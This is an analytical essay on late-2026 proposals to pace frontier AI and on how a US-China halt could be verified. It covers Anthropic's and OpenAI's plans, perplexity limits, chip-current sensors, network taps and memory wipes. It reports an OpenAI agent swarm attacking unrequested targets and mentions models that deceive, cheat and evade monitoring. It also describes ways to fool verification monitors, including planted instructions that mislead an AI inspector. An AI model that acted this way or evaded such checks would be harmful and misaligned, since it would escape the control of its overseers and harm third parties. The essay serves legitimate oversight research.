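In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

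Amodei thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers now have something to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of an early halt can reply that a later one needs more intrusive inspections, as Scher and colleagues argue.

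Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the plan does not involve halting training.

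In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

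The company also made two commitments that took effect immediately. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. A passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts* acknowledges that this wait is much shorter than the 60 days or more that Amodei wants the law to require. It is also about a twentieth of the nine months in the AI Futures Project's version.

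A 14-day wait before a new model can work on its successor gives researchers time to examine the new model first. The wait slows progress only a little, since staff can keep working with the previous model.

Nobody outside the company can check the promise from public information. An embedded evaluator could search the logs for research jobs that used the new model, but would also have to make sure the logs covered every chip. According to Lifland, the evaluator would also need to confirm that no research done through customer accounts, or with another company's models, was reaching the company. Much would depend on definitions, such as when training ends and whether a model counts as an advance. The six-week delay is easier to check, because an evaluator would only have to confirm that no large training run had started on any of Anthropic's clusters.

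Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this kind of arrangement is enough. He agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by asking for a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that such a law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best safety practices woefully inadequate, and objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example.

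### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they hope AI companies will agree on these limits, and would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

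The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods increased and human abilities grew. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone independent decides when the safeguards are good enough, but it would be fair if each company decided for itself.

A limit on intelligence also needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. For each word, testers record the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

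loss = the average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. If it improved to 1/6, its perplexity would fall to 6. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to train any model below a set perplexity until researchers reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

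Unlike a limit in FLOP, a perplexity limit would not need regular tightening as algorithms improved, because a model trained with a better algorithm would reach the limit sooner. Tenobrus of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Perplexity is also easy to test, since an auditor with access to the model could calculate it by running the model on a fixed set of texts.

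On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

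Kaplan also argues that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Secret test questions, the usual defence, work against companies that want a high score, but here the company would want a low one. For general tests of ability, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors briefly train a model on the tested tasks to reveal any hidden skills. A check like this would help enforce a limit on loss only if auditors could also examine how the company had trained the model.

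The third objection is that companies under a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Anthropic also worries that companies would spend the delay finding better ways to train, the same software overhang that Lifland describes.

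Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder for an outsider to check. An auditor can calculate a model's loss in an afternoon, but finding out how much AI contributes to research means following the work of a whole company, probably with the kind of logs that Larsen and Dean propose.

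### A joint slowdown after a warning shot

None of these measures would bind China. In October, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) tried to explain why one country cannot solve the problem by slowing down alone. It was written for people who wanted a slowdown for everyday reasons such as job losses. There were many of them; in a poll that month, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The essay describes verification methods that a country can use by itself and others that need its rival's cooperation. It ends with a short scenario in which the two countries combine these methods after a "warning shot", an AI incident that alarms governments without destroying their ability to respond.

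A warning shot could create the political will that earlier plans lacked, but the equipment to verify a halt would still be missing. Auditors can enforce a partial slowdown inside the United States because the law can give them access to a company's logs, code and staff. American inspectors in China would need similar access to tell permitted work from forbidden research, and the Chinese government could help companies cheat. It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

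The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion. If the two governments had prepared nothing, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. With preparation, they could instead fit equipment that lets data centres serve customers but not train models. A hurried joint slowdown might therefore be stricter than a planned one, because nobody could verify anything milder.

The August commentary in AI Frontiers is more hopeful about inspectors, who could audit a company's largest computing jobs to see whether AI was doing research on its own successors. This would catch a large project on a declared cluster, but it would be less effective against many small experiments and would not detect work at an undeclared site.

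Foreign policy specialists began discussing China as soon as Amodei's first essay appeared, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the companies' commitments within days. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if both countries agreed in advance on warning signs and enforceable brakes. But Wagman argues that holding back makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is under restraint too.

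The terms might be harder to settle than the inspections. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead, and to keep export controls on chips while negotiating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that restrains both countries. If Salib is right, China would reject a slowdown on the terms that make it acceptable to American companies.

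In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use it to exchange information quickly after a warning shot, but neither side could use it to verify what the other said.

### Can a slowdown stand in for a halt?

Under Larsen and Dean's cap, a company could still train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 15% of that is 255,000. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could match Grok 4's training compute in about 57 days. OpenAI would have less compute left for experiments, which would cause most of the delay, but the cap would not prevent the next record-breaking training run.

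The audits are also better suited to a slowdown than a halt because of how accurate they are. If auditors lost track of 6% of OpenAI's chips, they would miss about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A slowdown could tolerate this error, because the hidden research would still be small compared with what the company had given up. Under MIRI's agreement, however, the same chips running at 40% of peak speed could exceed the training limit in about seven hours.

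*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five years of slow progress could reduce the risk more than a ten-year pause at a low level of AI capability, if companies used the time well. They could agree, for example, to avoid models that reason in ways people cannot read, and use extra compute to make up for the lost efficiency. Safety researchers would also have more capable models to study. The advantage over a pause depends on those models remaining safe to use, which MIRI doubts, and on the slowdown lasting much longer than the year the United States could probably manage alone.

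Auditing is the part of these proposals most useful for preparing a treaty. Companies that kept complete logs and registers of their chips would already have much of what a foreign inspector would ask for, and auditors would have learned where errors occur in the records. But China would have no reason to trust an auditor chosen by an American company or agency. The AI Futures Project expects that the two governments would find it harder to choose auditors together than the United States would alone, and that they would demand more access for them.

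The domestic slowdown can provide time to prepare a halt, but it cannot make a rival comply with the halt. How much it achieves depends mostly on when negotiations begin. If Washington opened talks on the day the cap took effect, it could offer China a restraint already working at home. If it waited until the year was nearly over, much of the American lead might be gone, and American companies would have a strong argument for ending the slowdown.

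## How ready verification was by December 2026

A one-year slowdown would help prepare a treaty only if engineers could finish the monitoring equipment in that time. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) described the people working on it as a small group of engineers. The field was growing, though. About 40 people attended an early workshop on verifying AI treaties (Cankaya, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*), and more than 100 attended a meeting in May 2026 (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*).

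These engineers had built and tested parts of a verification system. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) judged that the tools were not ready to deploy, and noted that they would allow data centres to switch back on after a treaty shutdown. The state of the tools therefore affects how much a halt would cost.

### Measuring a chip's current

One of the most encouraging results came in November, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson measured the current flowing into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a power cable. Earlier work by Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulated data and looked for undisguised training. The new paper used 23.4 hours of real recordings, covering idle time, inference and training, and considered five ways an operator might disguise the training.

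Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during declared inference and idle time only. The monitor raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern, so an inspector does not need to predict how a cheat would hide training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, disguised or not. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

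It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor with that error rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could respond only when many monitors went off together. But a harmless new program might also set off every monitor at once.

A bigger weakness is that the monitor relies on a recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of this recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of later idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training and later miss it, with no false alarms on permitted work to reveal the problem. Inspectors would need another way to confirm what the chips were doing during the recording.

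Chips also report their own temperature, power use, clock speed and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such figures, read once a second, to identify training with 98.2% accuracy when the operator was honest. Collecting them adds almost no overhead and reveals neither the model's weights nor its training data. However, the figures pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could alter them or replay old ones. Engineers could secure that software or check the figures against outside sensors like Kimpson's.

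Publicly owned supercomputers could provide more test data. Switzerland's Alps, for example, has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips and trained Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public. Its operators could publish readings from known jobs without giving away trade secrets. This would help researchers compare verification methods on real training runs, but would not check anyone a treaty partner suspected of cheating.

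### Recording what enters and leaves

A current sensor can detect training, but it cannot identify the model that a chip is running. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes a system that could do both and that governments could add to existing data centres:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
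2. The foreign verifier receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks random entries. The operator must feed the matching data into a guarded set of computers with no outside connection.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and release only an answer that both sides have agreed on in advance, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

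Neither country would have to trust the other's chips, because the guarded room would hold at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The system could release an answer only after comparing the results from all three.

Other work fills in parts of this design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world, and a gateway that removes hidden signals the hashes would miss. Together, these are meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work through those cables. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares how fast ordinary processors and specialised network hardware compute hashes. According to Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers can also place taps inside a data centre. These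 would capture the large exchanges between training chips, which do not pass through taps at the boundary.

Re-running the work is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so the same calculation done in a different order can give a slightly different result. Results might therefore differ even when nobody has cheated, and a cheat could hide information in the differences. Cankaya proposes that operators record the exact weights, software, chip type and chip arrangement, and how many requests the chips handled together at each step. A program could then reproduce the original arithmetic on other hardware. Cankaya has a proof of concept but has not optimised it for speed.

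The guarded room would also have to leak almost no information. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a page that describes a new training method would take less than half a minute. Cankaya considers almost any leak to the verifier unacceptable, because even a few bits could matter. One such room might need only three server racks, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data centre. But a country with many data centres would need many rooms or a secure way to send data to a shared one.

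### Wiping the memory between jobs

Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step adjusted, so those weights have to be stored between steps. If a verifier regularly emptied the chips' memory and then allowed only approved models back in, a hidden run would keep losing its progress.

Memory wipes would help most in combination with slow network links. Suppose inspectors limit each rack to ten megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. A full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take more than a day to send. But Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with updates shrunk to 1/146 of their size at four bytes per weight and exchanged only once every 30 steps. At that size per weight, the trillion-weight update would take about 46 minutes. If each step took ten seconds, the rack would compute for five minutes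 between exchanges, so training would be roughly ten times slower but still possible. A memory wipe would delete the changes each rack had made to its copy of the model, both since the last exchange and over the whole run.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an operator could prove that it had wiped a machine's memory. The verifier sends the machine a starting number, which the machine uses to calculate enough data to fill its whole memory. The verifier then requests the contents of random locations and allows too little time to calculate them again. A machine that keeps returning the correct contents must have stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else.

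The calculation has to be slow to repeat, so the machine must compute many more hashes than it stores. Amodo first worked out the time for 130 gibibytes of memory treated as a single block. Filling it would require 4.4 billion entries, but about 2,000 times as many hashes:

9.1 × 10^12 hashes ÷ 40.9 million per second ≈ 61 hours

Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made the wipe much faster. Each piece only had to be large enough to prevent cheating. The processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for an answer, so Amodo chose a size at which replacing a missing entry would take at least 65,536 hashes. Based on tests on hardware with Nvidia's H200 chips, Amodo estimates that wiping a tray of the newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the tray's working time.

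Disks take far longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive took about an hour and a half, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take over 24 hours. Data centres might keep their disks outside the racks that need wiping, or write to several disks at once. Amodo is still studying both ideas.

Amodo described only one complete wipe, on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It covered more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's two-gigabyte memory and an attached disk. On larger machines, the operating system and the chips' control software need some memory that nobody can wipe. Amodo thinks it can reduce this to less than one gibibyte. But if that much were left unwiped on each tray, 800 trays could together hold all the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model. The network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

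### From one rack to a rival's data centre

Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a method for re-running inference despite small numerical differences. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, which is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Such tests matter because a method that works when operators are honest may fail when someone tries to cheat.

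In a treaty, the opponent would be a state. Cankaya assumes that each side has some of the world's best hackers and can practise on secret copies of the equipment. The verifier still has one important advantage, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must evade every layer of monitoring every time.

This advantage disappears if the state can blame a mismatch on a fault. Two hashes might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat continue. Cankaya wants engineers to find out before deployment which faults are normal, and the two countries to agree on steps for investigating the rest. Testing a single rack for a few days would reveal few of the rare faults that would occur at a site with thousands of servers.

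Cankaya's design also needs guards. Sensors and inspectors would continuously monitor who enters the building, which machines they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sound. Tamper-evident seals and secret keys inside chips could help, but Cankaya would not rely on them alone. Location checks depend on such keys, so people on site would confirm where the equipment was.

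This largely avoids the three to seven years that MIRI expected secure add-on hardware to take. Cankaya aims for a system that engineers can build from existing types of components and install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet tested the complete system, and installation would begin only after that testing. A country that accepted the system would still have foreign-made devices on its cables and inspectors at its data centres.

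Some basic experiments are still missing. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell from response times whether data is in one server's memory or a neighbouring server's. Without such a test, someone cheating might pass a memory check by fetching the answer from another machine, unless inspectors disconnected the machines first.

### What governments had started

Under MIRI's gradual path, governments first track chips and later test monitoring methods together. Amodo's overview of current projects includes neither a national chip register nor a joint test by the United States and China. In July the AI Futures Project found that much of the core work was late or had not begun. Lucid's red team has government funding, but a joint test would also need Chinese and American specialists to try to defeat the same equipment and agree on what they saw.

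Amodo cites as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This helped both governments settle an argument about measurement methods. In a modest version for AI, each country could bring its own sensors to one neutral data centre, run agreed jobs and compare the alarms, without showing the other any secret model.

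Diplomatic progress had been less specific. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline gives governments a reason to begin, but they would still have to decide what the overseers could inspect.

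Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits or deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The companies that signed could use the Paris Call to try out monitoring equipment voluntarily, but it gives the United States and China no right to inspect each other's data centres.

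### When running a model helps to build the next one

MIRI's draft agreement allows existing models to stay in use because the models available in August 2025 seemed unable to help much with building superintelligence. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. An agreement signed in December 2026 on the same terms would allow these newer models to stay in use too.

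Writing most of the code does not make research proportionally faster. Suppose researchers spend 40% of a project on programming and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The whole project then takes 64% of its former time:

0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.64

The research would be about 1.6 times as fast, even with AI doing nearly all the programming. Experiments would still need chips, and a halt would ban the largest experiments. But AI that also chose better experiments and interpreted the results would speed up the other 60% of the work. The danger from running existing models therefore depends on how much of the research process they can do, which cannot be inferred from the share of code they write.

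MIRI's proposed ban on certain kinds of research would apply whether a person or an AI did the work. But enforcement would rely largely on interviewing and tracking scientists. If a few researchers directed thousands of AI agents, investigators would have far fewer people to interview, and governments would have to find out what the agents were doing.

Most of the equipment for detecting training would not help. To Kimpson's sensor, a model inventing a better training algorithm would probably look like any other inference. Its work would also leave the data centre as ordinary text, which slow network links are meant to allow. Stricter rules on the use of models would require different checks:

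| Rule | What the verifier must find out | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No large training runs | Whether chips are training | Current sensors, network limits, memory wipes, re-running samples |
| Only approved models may run | Which model produced an answer | Re-running samples |
| Approved models may not do forbidden research | What the answer was for | Re-running samples and reading their content |

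Checking for approved models is the easier way to restrict use. A treaty could allow models from before a certain date and make companies keep newer ones switched off, a permanent version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. The guarded computers would re-run a sample and check whether a permitted model gave the same answer. Companies would have more reason to oppose the treaty because they couldn't use their best products. Auditors would also have to look for newer models on unwatched chips, a loophole that Lifland sees in almost any such rule.

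If the newer models remained legal, inspectors would have to judge how people used them. Cankaya considers secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to catch, and thinks a system that could catch it would also detect training and unapproved models. People could not read millions of samples a day, so Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors. In one existing design, Agentic Witnessing, an AI reads private files but may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits how many secrets can leak, but a cheat could plant instructions in the files to mislead the inspector. The inspector would also have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which is difficult because the same code might speed up a weather model or a language model.

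Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips run only permitted models. Lui also considers verifying training, which would let some training continue within agreed limits but is probably harder technically. The two kinds of verification overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and a developer adjusts its weights based on the results. A developer could generate the attempts on monitored chips, where they would look like legal inference, and adjust the weights on a small hidden cluster. Detecting this would require inspectors to examine the monitored chips' output.

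Small clusters are a further problem. MIRI would leave sets of 16 H100s unmonitored because they would need two years to reach its training ceiling, but they could run a finished model from the first day. Each set has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the largest openly published models. One set could support only a modest research project, but a government that secretly coordinated hundreds of them could do much more. If running models became the main danger, the training time would no longer justify the 16-chip limit, and lowering the limit would add many sites to a search that MIRI already expected to take two years.

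Monitoring how chips are used may still be worthwhile even if it covers only large clusters. A company with a million chips can run far more agents, and test far more of their ideas, than someone with 16. A first agreement could restrict AI research in big data centres and accept some risk from small sites, as long as hidden research stayed slow compared with the research the halt had stopped.

### The 10^24 limit a year later

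The ceiling in MIRI's draft has also become less strict since November 2025. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same computation would achieve about 3.3 times as much after 13 months. To keep its original effect, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Carlsmith's range for algorithmic progress would put the new ceiling between 1.6 × 10^23 and 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Barnett's highest figure, a sixtyfold improvement each year, would put it at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the size at which any training run would need approval.

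Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times MIRI's ceiling. At the middle estimate of threefold improvement a year, a developer could match it two years later with about a third of the ceiling. Matching the largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, would still take nearly three times the ceiling. The leading companies' training runs remain far above it, and the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is almost a thousand times the ceiling.

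The future pace of progress matters more than these estimates, which mostly describe research done by people. If AI doubled the pace, each year would bring two years' worth of improvements. Training would become nine times as efficient each year, and the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP within two years. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that ceiling in nine days.
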